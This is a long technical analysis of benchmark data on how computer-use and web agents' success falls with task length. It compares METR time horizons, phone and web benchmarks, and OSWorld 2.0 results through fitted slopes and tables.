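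The gentler slopes of the last three models are therefore only weak evidence of flattening. Testing later models on this suite is unlikely to show whether the trend is real, because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

### An assumed slope for OSWorld

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the analysis to nine existing benchmarks, including two that involve computer use, OSWorld and WebArena (a set of tasks on websites). METR chose benchmarks with published scores for many models and some information about how long the tasks take people.

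For some benchmarks, METR had scores for individual tasks or for groups of easy, medium and hard tasks, so it could estimate both a time horizon and a slope (β) for each model. It left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half the models had a β below 0.25, because the time humans needed for a task then predicted success too poorly for a time horizon to mean much.

METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, and one number can't determine both a horizon and a slope. It therefore assumed that the slope, β, was 0.6, roughly the average on its own software and research tasks. It took the human times from the original OSWorld experiment and divided them by 0.7236, the students' success rate, to allow for failed attempts. It then searched for the horizon at which a curve with that slope, applied to tasks of those lengths, would produce the model's actual overall score.

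The horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, but they were growing at a similar rate. METR suggested that inaccurate mouse clicks might explain some of the gap on OSWorld, but doubted that they explained the poor results on WebArena, where agents could read the page's structure instead of working from an image.

Like any fit that gives every model the same slope, this method assumes a shift, so it can't test whether progress on OSWorld was a shift. For example, given only the average scores of the invented agents in the earlier tables, METR's method would estimate a horizon of 2.6 minutes for the older agent and 6.2 minutes for all three successors. It would find the same shift for each successor, even though Successor B's curve flattened and Successor C's became steeper.

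The horizons in this example are close to the successors' fitted horizons, which were between 5.6 and 6.6 minutes. The assumed slope matters much more when scores are high. On the same five task lengths, an average score of 90% implies a 50% horizon of about 70 minutes if β is 0.6, but only about 25 minutes if β is 1.2. Both are well beyond the longest task, which takes 16 minutes. Applying the method to the 2026 OSWorld scores would raise the same difficulty.

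METR tested the method on benchmarks whose slopes it could also estimate. On its own suite, the horizons it calculated from overall scores were within a factor of two of the original estimates, and usually within 25%. The method did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a slope much steeper than 0.6, where it greatly exaggerated how far the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini exceeded those of weaker models.

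The figure of 0.6 may be slightly low. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves a little too shallow. METR then removed the penalty, which it considered a mistake.

### Where slopes held and where they weakened

On some of the other benchmarks, the slopes were free to vary. METR found that the slope, β, was about the same for weak and strong models on its own suite, on LiveCodeBench, and on practice problems in the style of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. This is the pattern a shift would produce. The human times for LiveCodeBench came from a rule of thumb of 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. Errors in these times would change the slopes by about the same factor for every model, so the slopes should still be comparable between models.

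The slopes did flatten on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and on Video-MME, which asks questions about videos. As models approached the maximum score on these benchmarks, the best ones scored only slightly lower on long questions than on short ones.

Neither result is good evidence that the models had become better at long tasks. GPQA Diamond has few questions and a narrow range of human times, and METR wanted to check whether errors in the answer key explained the low slope of OpenAI's o3-mini. Such errors would make a strong model's curve look flatter, as faulty tasks do.

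For Video-MME, METR used the length of each video as its estimate of how long the task takes a person, although a person can skip to the relevant part. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Longer tasks may explain little of this decline, because METR suspects that a question about an hour-long video requires about as many steps as a question about a short one.

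The same problem could affect OSWorld now that the best agents score close to the ceiling. If someone fitted a slope for each generation and found gentler slopes in newer ones, they would still have to rule out the ceiling and the benchmark's faulty tasks as the cause.

### No fit yet for computer use

The first future experiment METR listed was to collect task-level success rates for several benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena, to test how closely task length correlates with difficulty. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a β or k fitted to such data for successive computer-use agents.

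*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar et al., 2025) provides part of the data needed for such a fit. It gives the length of every OSWorld task in actions and uses those lengths to compare the efficiency of 16 agents. To compare the shapes of the agents' curves, we would also need to know which tasks each agent completed, with all agents run under the same step limit and on the same version of the benchmark.

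*DocOS* (2026) plots the pass rates of six graphical-interface agents against the number of steps a task requires. When the agents had documentation for the software, most passed nearly all the one-step tasks, and almost all failed nearly every task of more than four steps. The decline is very steep, but so few results fall between these extremes that even a breakdown by task length can't reliably distinguish one agent's slope from another's. Without the documentation, pass rates were often close to zero even on one-step tasks, so those agents were failing for reasons unrelated to length.

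## Success by task length within one benchmark

Without fitted curves for computer-use agents, the closest evidence comes from benchmarks that group tasks by length and list each model's success rate for each group. This gives a coarse curve of success against task length, usually with three points. Because the models attempt the same tasks, we can compare how much the success rate falls from the short tasks to the long ones for an older model and a newer one.

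The fall in log-odds of success from short tasks to long ones is a better measure of whether a model's success curve has flattened than the simplest comparison, which divides its success rate on long tasks by its rate on short ones. That ratio rises even when the curve shifts without flattening.

### Nineteen models on the same phone tasks

The widest comparison is on phones, where agents tap and swipe. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 557 tasks in working imitations of 17 apps, including WeChat, Amazon and Spotify. The apps return to the same state before each run, which removes the adverts and changing content that make results on live apps hard to compare. By human annotators' count, 282 tasks need at most five steps, 140 need six to ten, and 135 need eleven or more. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models all ran on the same scaffold with a limit of 50 steps, so differences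 between their results come mostly from the models.

The last two columns compare the longest band with the shortest.

| Model | Up to 5 steps | 6–10 steps | 11+ steps | Long ÷ short | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 31.4% | 14.1% | 32% | 1.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 25.7% | 13.3% | 35% | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.2% | 52.1% | 27.4% | 46% | 1.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.9% | 14.3% | 5.2% | 16% | 2.15 |
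| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.0% | 15.7% | 6.7% | 20% | 1.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 27.9% | 8.2% | 23% | 1.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 54.3% | 28.2% | 48% | 1.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.2% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 6% | 3.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 52.9% | 33.3% | 59% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.7% | 52.9% | 31.1% | 55% | 1.07 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 45.7% | 43.6% | 20.7% | 45% | 1.17 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 13.3% | 31% | 1.60 |
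| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 37.9% | 28.6% | 11.9% | 31% | 1.51 |
| Qwen-3.6-Flash | 38.3% | 25.7% | 9.6% | 25% | 1.76 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 39.0% | 31.4% | 15.6% | 40% | 1.24 |
| MobileAgent-v3.5 | 41.5% | 26.4% | 15.6% | 37% | 1.35 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 30.1% | 22.9% | 6.7% | 22% | 1.80 |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 17.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0% | – |
| V-Droid | 15.3% | 7.9% | 0.7% | 5% | 3.18 |

Every model succeeds less often in each longer band. GPT-5.5 leads on the shortest tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 on the middle ones and Gemini 3 Pro on the longest, all by small margins. GPT-5.5 solved one more short task than Opus 4.7, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 45 of the 135 long tasks against 42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

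GPT-5.5's success rate on the longest tasks was 46% of its rate on short tasks, compared with 32% for GPT-5. Its log-odds of success also fell slightly less, by 1.35 compared with 1.55. But that difference of 0.2 has a standard error of almost 0.4, and on the ln(−ln success) scale the change was slightly larger for GPT-5.5, at 0.90 compared with 0.86. A shift explains these results as well as flattening does.

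The Gemini models provide stronger evidence of flattening. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of the shortest tasks but only two of the longest, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 159 of the shortest and 45 of the longest. The fall in success with task length shrank from 3.16 to 0.95 in log-odds and from 1.15 to 0.65 on the other scale. A change this large would rarely occur by chance on either scale, although the older model's slope depends on its two successes on the longest tasks.

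However, success does not always fall less with task length in newer models. ByteDance's Doubao scored 39.1% overall on this test in version 1.6 and 29.3% in version 2.0, and its fall in log-odds as tasks got longer grew from 1.17 to 1.51. Across the table, a smaller fall is associated more closely with a high overall score than with a recent release date.

### Gains below ten steps

Splitting the fall in log-odds into two parts shows where the newer models improved.

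| Model | From up to 5 steps to 6–10 | From 6–10 steps to 11+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.19 | 1.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 2.41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.14 | 0.81 |

The newer models succeed almost as often on tasks of six to ten steps as on shorter ones. Beyond ten steps, GPT-5.5's success rate falls as much as GPT-5's did, and Opus 4.7's falls as much as Sonnet 4.5's. Sonnet 4.5 is a smaller model, so the Claude comparison mixes size with generation. Only the Gemini models improved in both ranges.

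The flat start may have little to do with length, since even on the shortest tasks the four best models all score between 56% and 59%. On 28.55% of the tasks, all 19 agents failed. The apps also matter, since Opus 4.7 completed 60% of the tasks in Chinese apps and 40% of those in English ones.

Tasks that no agent solves make a strong model's curve look flatter, just as faulty tasks do. If the unsolved tasks were spread evenly across the three bands and we removed them, GPT-5.5's log-odds of success would fall by 2.05 and GPT-5's by 1.86, so the newer model would have the steeper curve. Unsolved tasks are probably more common in the longest band, so this calculation is only a check on how fragile the comparison is.

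The 50-step limit affects results on long tasks. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5 took 2.9 times as many actions as the reference on the tasks it completed, and GPT-5.5 took 2.1 times as many. At those rates, GPT-5 would reach the limit on a task with about 17 reference steps, and GPT-5.5 on one with about 24. GPT-5 reached the limit in 136 runs and GPT-5.5 in 45. Some of the newer model's advantage on long tasks may therefore come from using fewer actions, and might shrink with a higher limit. It would not vanish, because many of these runs were stuck. In 83% of all runs that reached the limit, the agent repeated the same action at least three times in a row.

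### Web agents from 2024 to 2026

The phone results begin with models from 2025, so for agents from 2024 we use Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues created it for *An Illusion of Progress* (2025) because they thought existing web benchmarks were too easy. It has the same bands as the phone benchmark, with 83 easy tasks of up to five steps, 143 medium tasks of six to ten, and 74 hard tasks of eleven or more. They tested six agents, told them not to use Google Search, and had at least two people judge every run.

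The browser-software company Steel.dev compiles a leaderboard, *Online-Mind2Web*, that lists results by difficulty for five of these agents and for two versions of ACT-1, an agent from Enhans. For Operator, OpenAI's first computer-use agent, the medium and hard results below are calculated from its overall score and the averages that Xue and colleagues published.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard ÷ easy | Fall in log-odds |
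|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct with GPT-4o | 60.2% | 25.2% | 8.1% | 13% | 2.84 |
| Browser Use with GPT-4o | 55.4% | 26.6% | 8.1% | 15% | 2.65 |
| Agent-E with GPT-4o | 49.4% | 26.6% | 6.8% | 14% | 2.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 56.6% | 20.3% | 14.9% | 26% | 2.01 |
| Operator (January 2025) | 83.1% | 58.0% | 43.2% | 52% | 1.87 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 90.4% | 49.0% | 32.4% | 36% | 2.97 |
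| ACT-1 (July 2025) | 65.1% | 46.2% | 23.0% | 35% | 1.83 |
| ACT-1 (August 2025) | 81.9% | 54.5% | 35.1% | 43% | 2.12 |

All the 2025 agents keep a larger share of their easy-task success on hard tasks than the 2024 agents do. The improvement is less consistent when measured in log-odds. The fall in log-odds from easy to hard tasks grew from 2.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the newer model solved nearly all the easy tasks. The newer model's curve is also steeper on the ln(−ln success) scale.

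These two models' success rates overlap, so we can compare task lengths without choosing a scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate falls to 56.6%, the rate its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had on easy tasks, at a length between easy and medium. On hard tasks it does better than its predecessor did on medium ones. If typical tasks in the three bands take 3, 8 and 15 steps, which is a guess, the newer model matches its predecessor's easy-task rate on tasks roughly twice as long, and its medium-task rate on tasks at least roughly twice as long. This is consistent with the curve shifting toward longer tasks. The apparent steepening may arise because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's curve was not a straight line. Its success rate fell 36 points between easy and medium tasks and only 5 between medium and hard.

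Operator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a month apart, but Claude did better on easy tasks and Operator did better on medium and hard ones. Xue and colleagues found that Operator explored websites much more, taking 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference, while the other agents took about as many as the reference. They also saw Operator recheck the task's requirements and correct filters it had set wrongly. The way an agent works can apparently change how steeply success falls as tasks get harder, even within one generation. However, Operator solved 32 hard tasks and Claude solved 24, so chance could account for much of the difference.

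### How changes in grading affect the web results

Comparisons with later agents are much weaker because the grading method changed. Human judges graded the six agents in the original study. Xue and colleagues also built WebJudge, which uses a language model to decide whether a run succeeded, based on selected screenshots and the list of actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with human judges on 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from theirs by 3.8 points on average. But the gap varied by agent, with SeeAct scored 0.7 points too low and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9 points too low.

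OSU NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark, now keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic grading and has outsourced the human grading. Steel.dev does not indicate which leaderboard the ACT-1 figures come from. For some later agents, it lists both kinds of score, as reported by Yutori, which makes a competing agent. Claude 4.0 scored higher than Claude 4.5 with human judges (61.0% to 55.0%) but lower with WebJudge, the automatic grader (47.7% to 59.3%).

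Grading can also distort the measured relation between task length and success if a judge makes more mistakes on long runs. Xue and colleagues found this with two older automatic judges. One looked only at the final screenshot, and the other received so many screenshots that they overloaded the model. Both agreed with people less often as Operator's runs got longer, while WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high up to 80 actions.

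The highest scores from 2026 are not broken down by difficulty. Steel.dev lists 93.0% for GPT-5.4, as reported by OpenAI, and 97.0% for a Browser Use agent whose developer graded it with its own judge. If GPT-5.4's score is right, it failed 21 tasks. Even if all 21 were hard, it would have solved 72% of the hard tasks, far more than Operator's 43%, so the improvement would not be confined to short tasks. The best score from human judges, 78.7% for Yutori's own Navigator, does not support the same conclusion, because an agent could reach it by solving every easy and medium task and just 10 of the 74 hard ones.

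Scores also depend on the scaffold. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 scored 42.3% with SeeAct and 32.0% with Browser Use, both far below the scores that developers report for their newest agents. That project could have provided results for later models on fixed scaffolds, but its maintainers have paused adding them, according to *Online Mind2Web*, its web page for the benchmark. The websites also keep changing, and Xue and colleagues said they would replace tasks that stopped working.

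### Tasks that take people hours

The longest bands in these benchmarks start at only eleven steps. XLANG Lab designed OSWorld 2.0 to test much longer work. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times the median for the original OSWorld. Agents use desktop programs and 31 imitation web services, such as email and banking. New messages can arrive partway through a task and change what the agent must do, and the agent can ask a simulated user questions.

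One task is to claim expenses for a conference trip. The agent has to read the reimbursement policy, find receipts in the email account, check them against bank transactions, look up an employee number in an old claim, and fill in and submit the form. One agent submitted the claim after 492 steps and earned a partial score of 0.76, because it had made small errors in the daily allowances and left out some images.

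Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and binary completion requires passing all of them. An agent that passed each checkpoint 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about a quarter of tasks with 27 checkpoints.

XLANG Lab reports binary completion for four models, broken down by how long the tasks take a human. Each model had up to 500 steps and used its highest reasoning setting. The numbers of completed tasks are in brackets.

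| Human time | Tasks | MiniMax M3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 8.0% (2) | 12.0% (3) | 20.0% (5) | 24.0% (6) |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 9.5% (2) | 14.3% (3) | 19.0% (4) | 19.0% (4) |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 4.2% (1) | 8.3% (2) | 16.7% (4) | 16.7% (4) |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 0.0% (0) | 9.5% (2) | 5.0% (1) | 4.8% (1) |
| 163–360 minutes | 17 | 0.0% (0) | 0.0% (0) | 0.0% (0) | 0.0% (0) |

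The success rates of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fall little over the first three bands, but both models complete almost no tasks longer than 137 minutes. Some decline is very likely real. If length made no difference, there would be only about a 1% chance that at most one of GPT-5.5's 15 successes would be among the 38 longest of the 108 tasks.

All four models failed all 17 of the longest tasks. This is weaker evidence than it appears for XLANG Lab's claim that task length is a hard limit for current agents, because an agent with a true success rate of 16% would fail all 17 about one time in twenty. The four results are also not fully independent, since the models attempted the same tasks and a few unusually difficult ones would affect every model.

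We can also compare the decline with METR's curves for software tasks, which typically had a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. From GPT-5.5's 16.7% at around 110 minutes, that slope gives about 10% at 220 minutes. An agent with a 10% success rate would fail all 17 of the longest tasks about one time in six. Across the two longest bands, we would expect four or five successes at that slope. GPT-5.5 had one, which would happen about 5% of the time. The decline may be steeper than METR's, but the starting point of 16.7% is based on only four successes.

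The human times are also rough. Two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as 10–30 minutes or 2–5 hours, and XLANG Lab combined the midpoints, so many tasks have the same time. The zeros depend on the strict scoring, since partial scores remained high on the longest tasks.

These results are very weak evidence about change between generations. All four models are from 2026, and Opus 4.8, which has the best overall completion rate at 20.6%, is missing from the breakdown by time. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are the closest to an older and a newer model, but they also differ in size. Opus 4.7's success rate was 1.5 times Sonnet 4.6's on tasks under 90 minutes and 1.3 times on longer tasks. From the shorter to the longer tasks, the log-odds of success fell by 1.0 for Opus 4.7 and 0.8 for Sonnet 4.6. The difference between these falls has a standard error of 0.9, so the table is compatible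 with flattening, steepening or no change in shape.

### Longer tasks of a different kind

Success can decline with task length even when errors cannot build up over a run. Xue and colleagues tested a simple program that typed one query into Google and opened one of the results. On 100 of their web tasks, it solved nearly half of the easy ones, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. The program took the same two steps every time, so tasks with longer reference solutions gave it no more chances to make a mistake. It did worse on hard tasks because a search is less likely to find what they require.

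*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025), a test of agents on business software, shows a larger drop. It compares 136 simple tasks, such as picking a date from a calendar, with 90 complex ones, such as collecting figures from several tables or filing an expense report. People needed an average of 5.6 steps for the simple tasks and 41.4 for the complex ones. The researchers work at UiPath, an automation company, and tested the company's own agent with three different models. The results are averages over three screen resolutions.

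| | Simple | Complex | Complex ÷ simple | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 66.7% | 9.5% | 14% | 2.95 |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 70.3% | 10.5% | 15% | 3.00 |
| UiPath's agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 11.9% | 17% | 2.78 |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 mini | 77.0% | 18.4% | 24% | 2.70 |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 | 84.8% | 19.4% | 23% | 3.14 |
| People new to the software | 97.9% | 61.2% | 63% | 3.39 |

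With the same UiPath scaffold, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with the newer GPT-5 multiplied the success rate by 1.2 on simple tasks and by 1.6 on complex ones. In log-odds, however, the gain was larger on simple tasks (0.9) than on complex ones (0.6). The results for complex tasks are less reliable than they appear because some tasks seem to be missing. The percentages at each resolution correspond to whole numbers out of 67 tasks, not 90.

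Cristescu and colleagues call the drop a capability cliff and attribute it to basic limits in how agents remember, plan and keep track of their work. Their argument relies on the ratio of agent to human performance, which is 68–87% on simple tasks but only 15–32% on complex ones. In log-odds, however, people's performance fell more than any agent's in these averages.

The averages understate the drop from simple to complex tasks because they include runs on a 4K screen, where agents often clicked in the wrong place and failed even the simple tasks. At the lowest resolution, Claude completed 89.0% of the simple tasks and 11.9% of the complex ones, a fall of 4.1 in log-odds. If its chance of error had been the same at every step of both, it would have completed about 42% of the complex tasks. The same calculation for GPT-5 at that resolution gives 64%, but the actual figure was 17.9%.

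People also scored below this prediction, at 61% instead of 85%, so the complex tasks seem to be harder per step for people as well as agents. They require the agent to apply business rules, remember which records it has already handled, and often submit the answer in an exact data format, where one mistake fails the whole task. An agent could improve a lot at any of these without getting better at long tasks in general.

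Such a drop can appear even when tasks are short. *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GIMP and LibreOffice, which are also in OSWorld, but its tasks combine several functions of a program. Most take an expert fewer than ten steps, and the longest takes 14. Existing agents completed between 0% and 8% of these tasks. Agent S3 with GPT-5, which had come close to human performance on OSWorld, completed 6% in GIMP and 8% in LibreOffice.

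Liu and colleagues then had an agent explore each program in advance and save the procedures that worked. Using these procedures, the agent completed 33% of the combined GIMP tasks and about 30% of the LibreOffice ones. The tasks were as long as before, so much of the earlier failure came from not knowing how to use the software.

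## The same models on short and long benchmarks

Together, the two versions of OSWorld cover a much wider range of task lengths than either does alone. The median task takes a person about two minutes in OSWorld-Verified, the reissued original, and about 48 times as long in OSWorld 2.0, a gap of 5.6 doublings. If a model has a score on both, we can calculate the slope of the line between them. No source reports these slopes, so we calculated them from published scores, treating every task in a benchmark as if it took the median time.

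### Claude Opus 4.8, step by step

Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, according to *OSWORLD 2.0*. The curves described earlier make very different predictions for tasks 48 times as long.

| Curve | Calculation | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.835^48 | 0.02% |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | log-odds of 1.62 − 0.6 × 5.58 = −1.73 | 15% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 0.835^(48^0.6) = 0.835^10.2 | 16% |

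On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of the tasks (20 of 108) when it took one action per step, and 20.6% when it could batch several. The 95% confidence interval for the one-action result is about 12% to 27%, so the result is consistent with both the logistic and the Weibull predictions.

We can also calculate the slope β from the two scores. A success rate of 18.5% is a log-odds of −1.48, so the log-odds fell by 3.10 over 5.58 doublings, a slope of 0.56. With batched actions the slope is 0.53. Both are close to the average of about 0.6 that METR found on its software and research tasks.

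### The first models tested

XLANG Lab's first round of tests, on the June 2026 release of the tasks, included nine combinations of model and action setting that also have a short-benchmark score.

| Model | Actions | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, binary | β | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | single | 72.1% | 8.3% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | single | 82.8% | 13.9% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
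| Claude Opus 4.7 | batched | 82.8% | 18.2% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | batched | 78.7% | 13.0% | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | single | 83.5% | 18.5% | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | batched | 83.5% | 20.6% | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| MiniMax M3 | single | 75.2% | 4.6% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2.6 | single | 73.1% | 4.6% | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | single | 73.3% | 2.8% | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The short-benchmark scores for Sonnet 4.6 and the last three models are official results, copied by Yutori. R&D World (2026) took GPT-5.5's score from OpenAI's launch materials. Opus 4.7's score is the least certain because it comes from an aggregator, gentic.news. XLANG Lab reported that frontier agents score 79–83% on the short benchmark. If Opus 4.7 scored 79%, its single-action slope would be 0.56 instead of 0.61.

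The Claude and GPT slopes range from 0.53 to 0.61, with standard errors of 0.05 to 0.07, so 108 tasks are too few to distinguish them. Batching alone changed Opus 4.7's slope by 0.06, more than the difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 with single actions. The order of those two models also depends on the scale, since Opus 4.8 has the lower β and Sonnet 4.6 the lower k. These results show no sign of flattening from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8.

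MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.7-Plus all did slightly better than Sonnet 4.6 on the short tasks. On the long tasks, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.6 completed five each and Qwen 3.7-Plus completed three, while Sonnet 4.6 completed nine. These counts are small, but the three models' partial scores of about 22%, compared with 41.5% for Sonnet 4.6, suggest a real gap. Models that score nearly the same on two-minute tasks can therefore differ greatly on tasks that take hours.

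All these models date from 2026. Extending the comparison back to 2024 would tell us little, because the early agents would fail almost every task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best score on the original OSWorld was 22.0%, and a slope of 0.6 from that score implies about one completed task out of 108. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, would be a more useful test, because the same slope from its score of 62.9% implies about six completed tasks.

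### Results since June 2026

Newer models complete many more of the long tasks. The table lists binary completion and partial scores separately, and includes models with only a partial score available.

| Model | Binary | Partial | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.1% | 72.9% | Anthropic |
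| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 26.9% | 62.0% | Snorkel AI |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 19.4% | 52.3% | Alibaba |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI |
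| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | Google |

Anthropic's three results come from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, and each is an average of five runs. Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, keeps its own leaderboard for *OSWORLD 2.0*. The other developers' results come from Steel.dev, which notes the task release and conditions where it knows them.

Those conditions matter because XLANG Lab revised the tasks in August. Anthropic used the revised tasks with further fixes to their set-up and grading, and warns against comparing its results with earlier ones. Claude Opus 5's partial score was 70.6% in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), published in July, and 75.4% on the repaired tasks. Fable 5's score also rose on the repaired tasks, by almost seven points. OpenAI and Google used only the tasks that run offline.

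Snorkel AI's two results for Opus 5 at maximum effort probably come from different releases too. The leaderboard doesn't show which release each entry used, but the lower entry's partial score is close to Anthropic's July figure, and the higher entry's is close to Anthropic's later figure. The higher binary score, 44.33%, also doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of 108. If it comes from a single run, it fits 43 out of 97. Counting the other 11 tasks as failures would give 39.8%, almost the same as Anthropic's 39.6%.

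Partial scores cannot replace binary ones. Simular Sai and Fable 5 have almost the same partial score, but Fable 5 completes 36% of the tasks and Sai 28%. Epoch AI charts binary completion, whereas Steel.dev ranks models by partial score, and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists only partial scores. Anthropic's July document described Opus 5's partial score of 70.6% as a "first-attempt success rate". A reader who took this for binary completion would calculate a slope of 0.13 and conclude that task length had almost stopped affecting success.

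### Have the newest models flattened?

Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, almost the same as Opus 4.8. Its slope is 0.36 with Anthropic's binary result and 0.43 with Snorkel AI's lower one, compared with 0.53 for Opus 4.8 with batched actions. Fable 5, which scored 86.0% on the short benchmark, has a slope of 0.43. The Weibull k also falls, from 0.56 for Opus 4.8 to between 0.42 and 0.49 for the newer models. On both scales, the relation between task length and success looks flatter for the newer models.

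The gap between 0.53 and 0.36 is about 2.5 standard errors, more than we would expect by chance, but it includes the effect of the repaired tasks. If Snorkel AI's lower entry uses the June release, the fairer comparison is between 0.53 and 0.43, which differ by only about 1.5 standard errors. These standard errors treat the two models' results as independent, but the models attempted the same tasks, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller.

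Some models have a score only on the long benchmark, but we can still put a rough upper limit on their slopes. If MiniMax M3.1 Flash solved 90% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks, about as many as the best agent on record, its slope would be 0.57. Any lower score would make the slope gentler. The older MiniMax M3 had a slope of 0.74. However, M3 took actions one at a time while M3.1 Flash batched them, and the two may have been tested on different releases of the tasks.

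A shift of the whole logistic curve could still explain the results for Opus 5, because short-benchmark scores are close to their ceiling. Epoch AI judged about a tenth of the original short tasks to be seriously broken. If no agent can pass those, Opus 4.8 already solves 93% of the rest. On the long tasks, the score rose from 20.6% for Opus 4.8 to 31.4% for Opus 5, a gain of 0.57 in log-odds. The same gain on the working short tasks would raise the overall short-task score only from 83.5% to 86%. Opus 5 actually scored 83.4%, and chance could easily produce a difference that small on 361 tasks. If Anthropic's 39.6% is used for the long tasks instead, a shift predicts 87%, which is harder to reconcile with the data but still possible. Without allowing for broken tasks, the 0.57 gain would predict a short-task score of about 90%, far above the actual one.

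Faulty tasks can also reverse the order of the slopes. After the same correction, the slope is 0.68 for Sonnet 4.6, 0.65 for Fable 5 and 0.72 for Opus 4.8 with single actions. Fable 5 no longer looks much flatter than Sonnet 4.6. Opus 5 still looks much flatter, with a slope of 0.53 using Anthropic's result, but its gap from Sonnet 4.6 shrinks from three standard errors to about one and a half.

### When the median stands in for every task

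Both benchmarks contain tasks much shorter and much longer than their median. Averaging over a spread of lengths pulls success rates towards 50%, which makes a logistic curve look flatter than it is. If lengths in each benchmark vary about as much as the human times suggest, correcting for this raises the slope for Opus 4.8 with single actions from 0.56 to about 0.61 and the slope for Opus 5 from 0.36 to about 0.38, so the difference between the models remains.

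The constant-hazard prediction is far more sensitive. Suppose a tenth of the short tasks are faulty, the lengths of the rest vary as widely as the students' times did, and tasks in OSWorld 2.0's five time bands typically take 30, 65, 110, 150 and 220 minutes. A constant hazard that matches Opus 4.8's short-benchmark score then predicts about 17 completed tasks out of 108, or 16%, instead of the 0.02% from the first calculation. The overall scores therefore don't rule out a constant hazard.

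Results by task time are better evidence against a constant hazard. If the hazard were constant, about 11 of those 17 successes should be on tasks of under 45 minutes. Opus 4.8 has no published breakdown by time. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each completed 14 or 15 tasks, but only 5 of Opus 4.7's and 6 of GPT-5.5's were under 45 minutes. Their success was spread more evenly over the first three time bands than expected under a constant hazard, although the counts are small.

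Errors in the human times matter less for comparing models, because they change every model's slope by the same factor. If skilled users would have taken half as long as the students did on the original benchmark, the true ratio is 96 instead of 48, and Opus 4.8's slope falls from 0.56 to 0.47. If the annotators' estimates for OSWorld 2.0 are double the true times, the slope rises to 0.68.

### Step limits and effort

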